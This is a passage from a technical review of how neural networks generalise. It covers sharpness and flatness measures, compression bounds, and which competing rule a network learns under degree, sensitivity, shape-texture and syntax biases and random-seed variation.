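A sharp minimum can therefore generalise exactly as well as a flat one, since both can represent the same function. But training may never reach the rescaled weights. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent is unstable above a sharpness of 20, so it would not stay at (10, 0.1). Wilson also points out that SGD and weight decay depend on how we parameterise the network. A measure with the same dependence could still be informative about which solutions training prefers.

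### Measures that survive rescaling

In 2021, Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness, which limits each weight's movement in proportion to its size. If each weight in the example can move by up to 0.1, the loss rises to at most 0.022 at (1, 1) but to 0.52 at (10, 0.1). If each weight can move by up to 10% of its own size, the maximum is 0.022 at both points, because the change in ab depends only on the percentage changes. For the same reason, adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function.

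Some other measures correct only for the rescaling of whole layers, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* notes that rescaling single neurons can still change them. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) addresses this with a measure for one chosen layer and works out how the measure behaves when neurons are rescaled individually.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's logits. If the classifier fits its training data, scaling up the logits lowers both the sharpness and the cross-entropy. Dividing the logits by their standard deviation removes this effect.

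### Comparing measures on thousands of networks

Rescaling shows what could go wrong with a measure, but experiments are needed to find out how well the measures work on networks that people actually train. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on convolutional networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained all 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10 until the training loss was about 0.01. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000 networks.

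They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A ranking is correct when the network with the larger generalisation gap has the higher value. The last column of the table averages the correlation over groups of networks that differ in only one setting.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
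|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Product of the layers' largest singular values (spectral bound) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along each path from input to output) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness with changes scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
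| True gap plus random noise of two percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The best measure here is a form of sharpness that accounts for the size of the weights. Its correlation of 0.484 means it ranks about 74% of pairs correctly. The spectral bound ranks only about 23% correctly, although it comes from a theorem in which smaller values guarantee a smaller gap. The theorem is correct, but its guarantee is too weak to constrain these networks.

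Averaging one setting at a time makes it harder for a measure to score well by tracking only one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on network depth, with guesses where depth didn't differ, would score 0.362 over all pairs but only 0.11 in the last column. They also tested whether each measure still gave information about the gap when any two of the settings were already known. Scaled sharpness did best on this test too, but the other five settings still varied, and any of them could have changed both the sharpness and the gap.

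Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that a measure's average performance can hide failures. They tested 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each comparison changed one setting, such as the depth from 2 to 3, and used ten runs of each version. For every measure, they found at least one comparison in which it wrongly predicted which network would generalise better in every pair of runs.

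This is a strict standard, since one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail it. But many measures were wrong in most of the comparisons that changed depth. Most measures did well when the size of the training set changed, and norms did better than other measures when the learning rate changed. The comparisons of width contained little information, because only 328 out of 4,000 showed a difference in generalisation larger than the noise.

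Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to show why a measure can predict generalisation well without causing it. The maximum-margin classifier has a valid bound on its true risk that grows with the norm of the learned weights. The norm can reflect how hard the data are to separate, so the bound may track the risk closely. But multiplying the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times worse without changing the classifier's predictions.

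The sign of a correlation can depend on which setting the experimenter varies. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), the distance from the initial weights has a correlation of −0.34 across learning rates and 0.19 across weight decay strengths. On out-of-distribution data, the correlations are −0.18 and −0.02.

### Sharpness in modern networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger models, mostly transformers. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. They found neither a strong correlation between sharpness and test error nor the weaker pattern that the flattest models generalise well.

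- For 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- For 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, sharpness did not predict which had the lowest ImageNet error. On out-of-distribution images, the flatter models did worse.
- For 50 of the hundred language models from *BERTs of a feather*, the correlation was never above 0.04, even on tests where the models' errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

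They also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the setting of the earlier studies. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks generalised better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure.

The learning rate may explain much of this pattern. Larger learning rates lead to flatter solutions, as the stability limit suggests. When a network trains from scratch, a larger learning rate often improves generalisation as well, so flatter solutions tend to be more accurate. In fine-tuning, a large learning rate can damage the pretrained features that help on unfamiliar images, so flatter solutions can be less accurate on those images.

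Even in a model where sharpness is useful, the right definition of sharpness depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this for diagonal linear networks with uncorrelated inputs. With a suitable scaling, the average rise in the loss under random changes gives the ℓ1 norm of the solution, and the worst-case rise gives its largest weight. The solution (0, 2.5) is therefore flatter than (1.67, 1.67) by the average measure but sharper by the worst-case measure. The average measure is the better guide when the true weights are sparse, and the worst-case measure is better when they are spread evenly.

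Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a similar dependence in two-layer ReLU networks. In some cases, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks fail to generalise, and sharpness-minimisation algorithms also fail to find networks that do. In still others, some of the flattest networks fail to generalise but the algorithms find ones that do, so something other than sharpness must influence which solutions they reach.

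### Sharp solutions from larger datasets

Most studies of flatness change the training method and keep the data fixed, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko (*Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, 2025) changed the amount of data. They trained some networks on a small dataset and others on a larger one that contained it, then measured each solution's flatness using only the loss on the small dataset. They moved away from the trained weights in 500 random directions until the loss exceeded 0.1, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the low-loss region.

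Networks trained on only 60 MNIST images had a much larger volume, measured on those images, than networks trained on all 60,000. But their test accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the networks trained on the full set. CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets showed the same pattern. The average and smallest distances mostly agreed with the volumes, so the result does not depend on one definition of flatness.

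In the same study, flatter solutions did generalise better when the training data stayed the same. Smaller batches gave larger volumes and higher accuracy, and so did an optimiser that minimises the highest loss near the current weights. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set gave smaller volumes and poor generalisation. These findings are consistent with each other if a smaller volume means that the weights contain more information, whether that information is useful or wrong. A network trained on 60,000 correctly labelled images contains more information than one trained on 60, and so does a network that has memorised wrong labels.

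Large volumes may still explain why training on 60 images never finds the better solution. Fan and colleagues suggest that good sharp solutions are rare among many bad ones, and that more data shrinks the flat solutions until the good ones are relatively large. In modular arithmetic and in a task of separating two spirals, however, networks trained on moderately large datasets sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that these tasks may have so many small solutions that together they fill a large volume, but did not count them.

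### The local learning coefficient

Another approach is to measure how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. For small c, and ignoring logarithmic factors, V(c) is proportional to c^λ. The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many weight settings can give the same function.

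For a single weight with loss w², the loss is below c when |w| is below √c, so V(c) = 2√c and λ = ½. With loss w⁴, V(c) = 2c^¼ and λ = ¼. If a model has N weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ = N/2. Directions in which the loss is flat, or flatter than a quadratic, make λ smaller, so 2λ is a kind of effective number of weights.

Rescaling the weights does not change the coefficient. Near both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the low-loss region of the two-weight model is a strip whose width is proportional to √c, so λ = ½ in both places. But λ can also be the same when the volumes differ. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = ½, although the low-loss region of the first is ten times as wide.

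Specifying the weights well enough to keep the loss within c takes about −log₂ V(c) bits, up to a constant that depends on the range of possible weights. Making c a thousand times smaller adds about 10λ bits. So λ determines how fast the description length grows with the required precision, but not the length itself.

### Estimating the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region of weights around a trained network where the outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of the trained network's. They weight this region by the distribution of initial weights, so its local volume is always finite and equals the probability that freshly drawn initial weights would land in it. They measure the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions,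 and usually allow 0.01 nats.

Scherlis and Belrose's method starts from the same random directions that Fan and colleagues used. For N weights, the volume estimate raises the distance the region extends in each direction to the power N. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which the region extends twice as far counts about 10³⁰¹ times as much. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume. Random sampling misses them, so the estimate almost always comes out far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more often along directions that appear flat according to the gradient statistics Adam keeps during training.

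For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. Taken as a description length, this is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. A computer normally stores a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so an ordinary file of the weights is a shorter description. Either the volume estimate is still much too low, or the initial distribution is a poor code for trained weights. Comparisons between similar networks are probably more informative than the absolute figure.

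Those comparisons mostly went as expected. The local volume of Pythia shrank during training as the model learned more. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one of them with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. That network generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume than the other. For much of training, however, until about 30,000 steps, its volume was larger, apparently because the extra term slowed its learning.

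Volume and λ do not always agree in practice. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance for Pythia, the volume shrank as if λ were N/2, the value for a model with no flat directions, but direct estimates of λ in neural networks are lower. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference arises because they used KL divergence instead of the loss, or because they weighted the volume by initial weights.

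Neither quantity is the same as compressed size. If a short program generated millions of weights that all had to be accurate to ten digits, the network would have a short description but a tiny volume. Grokking may be a real example. Fan and colleagues found that volume fell steadily in modular arithmetic while test accuracy rose, but they cite compression experiments by DeMoss and colleagues in which the network's complexity decreased.

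### What a short description guarantees

Unlike flatness, a short description comes with a guarantee that holds for every architecture and optimiser. Before seeing the data, give each possible function h a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples, every function satisfies

true risk ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

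This is the countable-hypothesis bound, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For one function fixed in advance, the training error is below the true error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). We choose a separate t for each function h so that exp(−2nt²) equals P(h)·δ. The probability that any function exceeds its limit is then at most the sum of these values, which is at most δ. With probability at least 1−δ, the limits therefore hold for all functions at once, including the one that training selects.

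To use compressed size, we give shorter files higher probability. For a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. Suppose a model trained on a million examples compresses to 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. With δ = 0.05, the test error is at most about 0.17 above the training error. A million weights stored at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, and the formula gives 3.3. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at that size.

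The bound is useful only if the network compresses to less than about 2.9 bits per training example. Random labels in ten classes contain 3.3 bits of information per example, so a network that has memorised them cannot be compressed enough, although the same architecture trained on true labels may be. The bound can therefore distinguish the two cases in the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which an account based on capacity could not do. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues for a network with millions of weights that limits its error on CIFAR-10 to at most 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

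PAC-Bayes bounds are a refinement that covers a distribution Q of acceptable weight settings by replacing ln(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence between Q and the prior P. If Q is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability p, this divergence is ln(1/p). A large local volume therefore improves a valid bound, as the flat-minima argument suggested, but flatness is only one way to save bits.

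All these bounds are loose. The model's description would have to be shorter than 300 bits to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point from a million examples. A held-out test set of 10,000 examples gives about the same guarantee for a model of any size.

### Do the bounds explain deep learning?

Wilson argues that generalisation bounds based on compressed size largely explain why overparametrised networks that can fit noise still generalise on real data. Large networks are flexible enough to fit the training data, and the solutions they reach are compressible, so the bounds predict good generalisation.

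Many generalisation bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that a single limit on the difference between training error and true risk holds for every function in a class. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning* that this approach fails for the class of all functions a large network can express. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that it can fail even when the class includes only the functions that training typically produces.

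The argument works for a linear classifier with one informative input and many noise inputs. Suppose the informative input adds 1 to the score of the right class, and the noise memorised during training adds 2 more on the training examples. On a new example, the memorised noise adds roughly nothing, so the score is about 1 and the answer is right. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the scores become 1 − 2 = −1 and every answer is wrong. The classifier therefore has almost no error on new data but 100% error on a dataset that was as likely to arise as the original, so any uniform bound has to allow for a difference of nearly 1 between the two error rates.

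The countable-hypothesis bound also fails on this example. Hoeffding's inequality limits errors in both directions, so with a negligible change in the constant, the bound must also hold for the reversed dataset. Therefore no code fixed in advance can describe these classifiers in much less than 2.9 bits per training example. The description is this long because it includes the memorised noise. But if we delete the weights on the noise inputs, the remaining classifier has a very short description and does just as well on new data.

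Wilson's claims and those of Nagarajan and Kolter can therefore both be right. Useful bounds exist for networks whose memorised details are few or removable, and computing one often involves compressing the network first. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that trained networks in general consist of a simple part, which predicts well and obeys uniform convergence, and a complicated part, which fits the remaining noise and does little harm to predictions. They review proofs for several linear models, but extending the result to realistic networks is an open problem.

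Nagarajan and Kolter also found that some published bounds grow with the size of the training set, although the actual generalisation gap shrinks. Dziugaite and colleagues saw the same behaviour in some norm-based bounds for shallow, narrow networks. These findings weaken a possible defence of loose bounds, that they at least capture the right trends.

A more basic objection is that even a tight bound certifies a model without explaining why training found it, since we have to train the network before we can compress it. Dziugaite and colleagues note that a held-out test set has the same limitation in an extreme form, since it estimates the risk accurately without explaining it. Wilson's partial answer is that architectures and real data both favour low Kolmogorov complexity, and that compressible solutions fill most of the available volume. He also says that larger models compress better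 after training than smaller ones, and calls the reason an open question.

Even a full answer would leave much of the inductive bias undetermined. Two networks with the same training error and the same compressed size get the same guarantee, even if they have learned different rules. The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so the two networks may disagree completely on inputs from other sources.

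## Training data that fit several rules: which rule a network picks

To find out which of two rules a network tends to learn, an experimenter can train it on data that both rules fit equally well, then test it on inputs where the rules disagree. The training loss does not favour either rule, so the network's answers on those inputs reflect its inductive bias. The design also works in reinforcement learning. For example, if the coin in a game always lies at the end of the level during training, an agent can get the same reward by learning to reach the coin or by learning to reach the end of the level.

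### A complete example with two inputs

Suppose there are two inputs, each +1 or −1, and the network sees three of the four possible pairs in training.

| x₁ | x₂ | In training | Product rule, x₁x₂ | Sum rule, x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −3 |

The product rule gives a positive output when the inputs match, and the sum rule only when both are +1. These are two of infinitely many functions that fit. The expression (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero on all three training pairs, so we can add any multiple of it without changing the fit. Every solution therefore has the form

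x₁x₂ + c(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂),

with output 1 + 4c on the unseen pair. The product rule has c = 0 and the sum rule has c = −1.

In a linear model with the four features 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 3c² + (1 + c)², which is smallest at c = −1/4. The output on the unseen pair is then 0, which favors neither a positive nor a negative answer.

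Dividing x₁ and x₂ by √d and x₁x₂ by d makes the features smaller, so the model needs larger weights to use them. The sum of squares is now smallest at c = −(d/(d + 1))². With d = 15 the output on the unseen pair is −2.52, and with d = 100 it is −2.92, close to the sum rule's −3. The data have not changed, so the preference comes entirely from the sizes of the features.

### Low-degree functions

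Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) show in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* that roughly these sizes occur in a wide network with random hidden weights. Any function of inputs that are +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. With d inputs and a suitable activation function, the squared size of a degree-k product in a typical hidden unit is of order d⁻ᵏ. If training adjusts only the output weights, higher-degree products therefore require larger output weights.

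Abbe and colleagues prove that such a network approaches the min-degree interpolator as its width and the number of inputs grow. Among all functions that fit the training data, this one has the smallest squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, with ties broken at the next degree down. In the example, it is the sum rule. The proof assumes that the target depends on only a few inputs, and the result depends on the activation function. With z², degree-1 products have no priority over degree-2 products, and with ReLU the preference for low degree is weaker.

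The theorem doesn't cover transformers, so Abbe and colleagues tested them on functions of 15 variables. They trained on every allowed input and then measured the coefficients of the learned function. When the target was x₀x₁ and the pair (−1, −1) never occurred, the transformers learned something very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1. A second target was a sum of products of neighbouring variables, arranged in a circle so that no position was special. They withheld every input that began with three −1s. The transformers again came close to the min-degree interpolator, even though it lacks the target's symmetry. These results are averages over ten runs, but the coefficients of the products in question were near zero, so the runs are unlikely to have split evenly between different rules.

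Ordinary multilayer networks showed a weaker form of the preference, and very large learning rates led to solutions with more of the high-degree terms. The preference could also fade when the target depended on many inputs or when each position in the transformer could attend only to earlier ones.

A preference for low degree can explain why networks often fail on problems longer than those in training. Parity, the product of all the inputs, is a standard test. If training inputs contain at most r values of −1, some function of degree at most r fits them all. With 15 inputs and r = 10, that function's squared test error is above one million by Abbe and colleagues' bound, although the correct answers are all 1 or −1. In their experiment with a multilayer network, the coefficient of the full parity shrank as they lowered r, and the coefficients of low-degree products grew.

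### Functions that rarely change

Another way to rank functions is by sensitivity, the number of inputs whose flip would change the output, averaged over all combinations of inputs. If we look only at signs, the product rule has a sensitivity of 2, because flipping either input always changes the answer. The sum rule has a sensitivity of 1. Preferences for low sensitivity and for low degree would both select the sum rule, so this example cannot distinguish between them.

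Sensitivity and degree are related in general, because the sensitivity of a function with outputs ±1 equals the average degree of its terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. But the two measures can rank functions in opposite orders. A function that is positive only when ten inputs are all +1 has degree 10, the highest possible, but a sensitivity of only 0.02 because its output is almost always negative. A function that copies one input has a lower degree, 1, but a higher sensitivity, also 1.

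*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time. Both were trained on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Other strings therefore had no correct label, so the way the networks labelled them reflected only their inductive biases. Both fitted all the training labels, but the transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions, meaning that flipping one input bit changed the output less often. Untrained transformers with widely spread random weights were also much less sensitive than untrained LSTMs, though the difference was smaller with standard initial weights.

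The networks also differed on tasks with a right answer. When the label was the parity of 4 of the 40 bits, transformers generalised from 30,000 examples, even with 5–20% of the training labels wrong. LSTMs fitted the training data but stayed close to chance on new strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, the most sensitive function possible, LSTMs generalised easily and transformers had trouble fitting even the training data.

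Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success on the 4-bit task. They also found no comparable difference in sensitivity between the two architectures on film-review data. On similar tasks with strings of varying length, the two did about equally well. The evidence for this preference is therefore strong for short artificial strings but weak for natural language.

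Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin offered an explanation for the preference in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). They proved that a transformer whose output depends on many positions at once must be in a very sharp region of weight space, where small changes to the weights stop it from computing the function. The region gets sharper as the input gets longer. For parity, the problem largely disappears if the transformer writes out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, because each step then depends on only two symbols.

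### One simple feature against many complex ones

In these Boolean tasks the competing rules use the same inputs. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave each rule its own input to see which inputs a network used. Each input alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. One input was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. In each of the other inputs, the classes alternated across five bands of values, which take four linear pieces to separate. They counted an input as simpler if the best classifier for it needed fewer linear pieces.

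Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network relied on by replacing a feature's values with those from randomly chosen examples. This breaks the link between the feature and the label but keeps the feature's distribution. Randomising the one simple input reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all the others changed neither accuracy nor confidence, even when there were 249 of them. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. When the experimenters removed the simple input, the same networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the banded inputs were not too hard to learn.

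The pattern also appeared with images. Each example placed an MNIST digit, 0 or 1, above a CIFAR-10 picture of a car or a truck, and each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

A network that ignores 249 useful features is also easy to fool, because a small change to the one simple feature changes the answer. This is compatible with the theorems on maximum margins, even though a classifier that used every feature would keep the examples further from its decision boundary. Those theorems concern the margin relative to the size of the weights, in the limit of long training with a loss that never reaches zero. Shah and colleagues' theorem, for a network with one hidden layer, instead uses a loss that is exactly zero once every score exceeds 1. After a few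 large steps, the network has removed nearly all the error by using the simple feature, and little gradient remains for learning anything else.

If that were the whole explanation, networks should use the complex features whenever the simple one leaves errors. Shah and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the simple input so that it could predict at most 95% of labels. Each of the other inputs now had seven bands and still predicted every label. Networks reached 98.4–99.9% accuracy on the training data but only 94.0–94.9% on test data, and they still did not use the banded inputs. They apparently memorised many of the noisy examples. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help, so the preference reduced accuracy here even on ordinary test data.

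### Texture and shape in images

Objects in photographs usually have both a typical shape and a typical texture, although nobody can make the two features equally predictive by construction. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) use shape or texture. They made 1,280 cue-conflict images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The usual score, shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

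People chose the shape in 95.9% of such answers, but a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so in only 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a random painting and trained the same architecture on the result. This network chose the shape in 81% of such answers. The architecture can therefore learn either cue, and the preference for texture depends on the data. Large shapes are often unnecessary for classifying ordinary ImageNet pictures. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five predictions 70% of the time, compared with 10% on the repainted images.

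Many later models have a much higher shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for one version of its largest model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested models that combine an image network with a language model.

| Observer or model | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 17.2 |
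| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22.1 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 31.2 |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 42.9 |
| Vision-language models, answering questions | 52.9–73.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | about 60 |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted ImageNet | 81 |
| 22-billion-parameter vision transformer | 87 |
| People | 95.9 |

Newer models still favour texture if they are trained like older ones. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks mostly followed texture on a small cue-conflict set, while networks that also learned from language relied more on shape. The preference can also be easy to change without retraining. Gavrikov and colleagues moved a vision-language model's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by rewording the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. The image network passes on information about both cues, and the language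 model then tends to suppress one of them.

The shape-bias score has serious problems. It depends only on the ratio of shape to texture answers, so, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from all classes, the average CNN named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so three quarters of its answers matched neither. Restricting the choice to the categories in the test raised the figures to 20% and 30%. These averages give the same networks, on the same images, a shape bias of 16% with all classes available and 40% with the restricted set.

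The images can also favour texture in ways that have little to do with the networks. The borrowed texture usually covers the background as well as the object. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. The people in the original study answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

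Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) made this last criticism in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They weakened one cue at a time, instead of putting two in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a coarse grid to disrupt the overall outline and a finer one to disrupt local parts. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

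| Observer or model | Texture reduced | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| Vision transformer | 92 | 93 | 64 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95 | 96 | 76 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50s support the first claim, since the same architecture became far more robust with better training. The second claim is less secure because the manipulations differ in strength. By the paper's own measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that can use either cue may also do well without texture and still follow texture when the two conflict, so these results don't refute the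 original finding.

The preferred cue also depends on the type of image. With one architecture and the same basic training recipe, Burgert and colleagues found the greatest reliance on texture in aerial and satellite images and on colour in medical ones. Claims such as "CNNs prefer texture" are therefore too general and should at least name the training data.

### Word order or sentence structure

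Forming questions in English is a well-known case where two rules can fit the same examples. To turn "The newt has eaten" into a question, we move "has" to the front. A learner might infer that the first auxiliary verb moves, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. Both rules also work for "The newt has seen the yak that can swim", but they give different results for "The newt that can swim has eaten". The first rule gives "Can the newt that swim has eaten?" and the second gives the correct "Has the newt that can swim eaten?"

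In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020), Tom McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained recurrent networks on data that fit both rules. Only networks with the sentence's tree structure built in learned the main-clause rule consistently. Early tests found that transformers also followed word order.

Later work with the same architecture reached a different conclusion. Shikhar Murty and colleagues found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) that transformers can switch to the main-clause rule if training continues long after accuracy on ordinary test sentences has stopped improving. Transformers of intermediate depth did this best. The earlier experiments had probably stopped too soon, so they measured which rule the networks learned first. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) that the training objective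 matters too. Transformers trained to predict every word of the sentence and the question generalised by structure, but those trained on several other objectives, such as predicting only the question, often did not.

Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis also showed in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) that training on sentences with one clause nested inside another pushes transformers towards the structural rule, even when those sentences don't show how to form the question. When they trained on a mixture of simple and nested sentences, changing only the random seed led some runs to settle on word order and some on structure, while others kept fluctuating between the two.

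### When the random seed decides

The seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, had a large effect in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, the study of 100 training runs described in the first section. All the runs started from the same pretrained language model, BERT, and learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a new output layer.

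Most of the training data fit the crude rule that one sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. The rule fails on "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge". The models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but their accuracy on such swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that the problem is widespread. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues retrained standard models for image recognition, medical imaging, language, health records and genetics, often changing only the random seed. Models that were equally good on held-out data differed on tests designed to resemble real use. For example, models that detect eye disease varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the held-out data.

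If the random seed can affect which rule a network learns, an inductive bias is best understood as a probability distribution over rules, given the data, the architecture and the training procedure. Each training run is one draw from that distribution. With a strong bias, nearly every run learns the same rule, while with a weak one the runs are divided. One run is not enough to tell how strong the bias is. Even if 20 runs all learn the same rule, the chance of a run learning a different one could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Averaging accuracy across runs can also hide a division, since an average of 50% on inputs where the rules disagree could mean that every network is inconsistent, or that half of them follow each rule perfectly.

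Singular learning theory predicts how uneven the distribution should be for an idealised learner. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use its formula for the probability that Bayesian inference gives to the region around a solution. The negative logarithm of that probability is, up to a shared constant and smaller terms,

nℓ + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the average loss and λ is the local learning coefficient from the previous section. If two rules fit equally well, the odds in favour of the one with the smaller λ are n raised to the power of the difference. A difference of ½, equivalent to one effective weight, gives odds of 100 to 1 with 10,000 examples. If one rule has a loss 0.01 higher but a λ lower by 50, it remains the more probable one until n reaches about 54,500. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a simple but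 unwanted rule could win in this way even when the data favour the intended one.

By this calculation, most runs should agree when the dataset is large. The BERT models differed, which suggests either that their solutions are almost equally complex by this measure or that brief fine-tuning does not sample from the Bayesian distribution. The second seems more likely, since every run started from the same pretrained weights and had little time to move away from them.

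### Models that converge

Other evidence suggests that networks are more alike than this scatter implies. Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different architectures, training data and objectives develop similar internal representations, placing the same pairs of inputs close together and the same pairs far apart. Larger and better-performing networks tend to be more similar, and the similarity appears even between image models and language models. In image generation, models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. One proposed explanation is that all these networks reflect the same structure in the data.

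The extent of convergence remains uncertain. Simon and colleagues cite recent work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that the apparent trend depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

Two networks can have identical representations and still follow different rules. For example, if both represent x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ in their hidden layers, one can output the product and the other x₁ + x₂ − 1. Similarly, the same image features in the vision-language models supported answers based on shape or texture, depending on the prompt. Comparisons of representations also mostly use ordinary inputs, where competing rules agree. The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible, because networks can converge on the same features but use them differently when those features conflict.

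### The choice of rules and encoding

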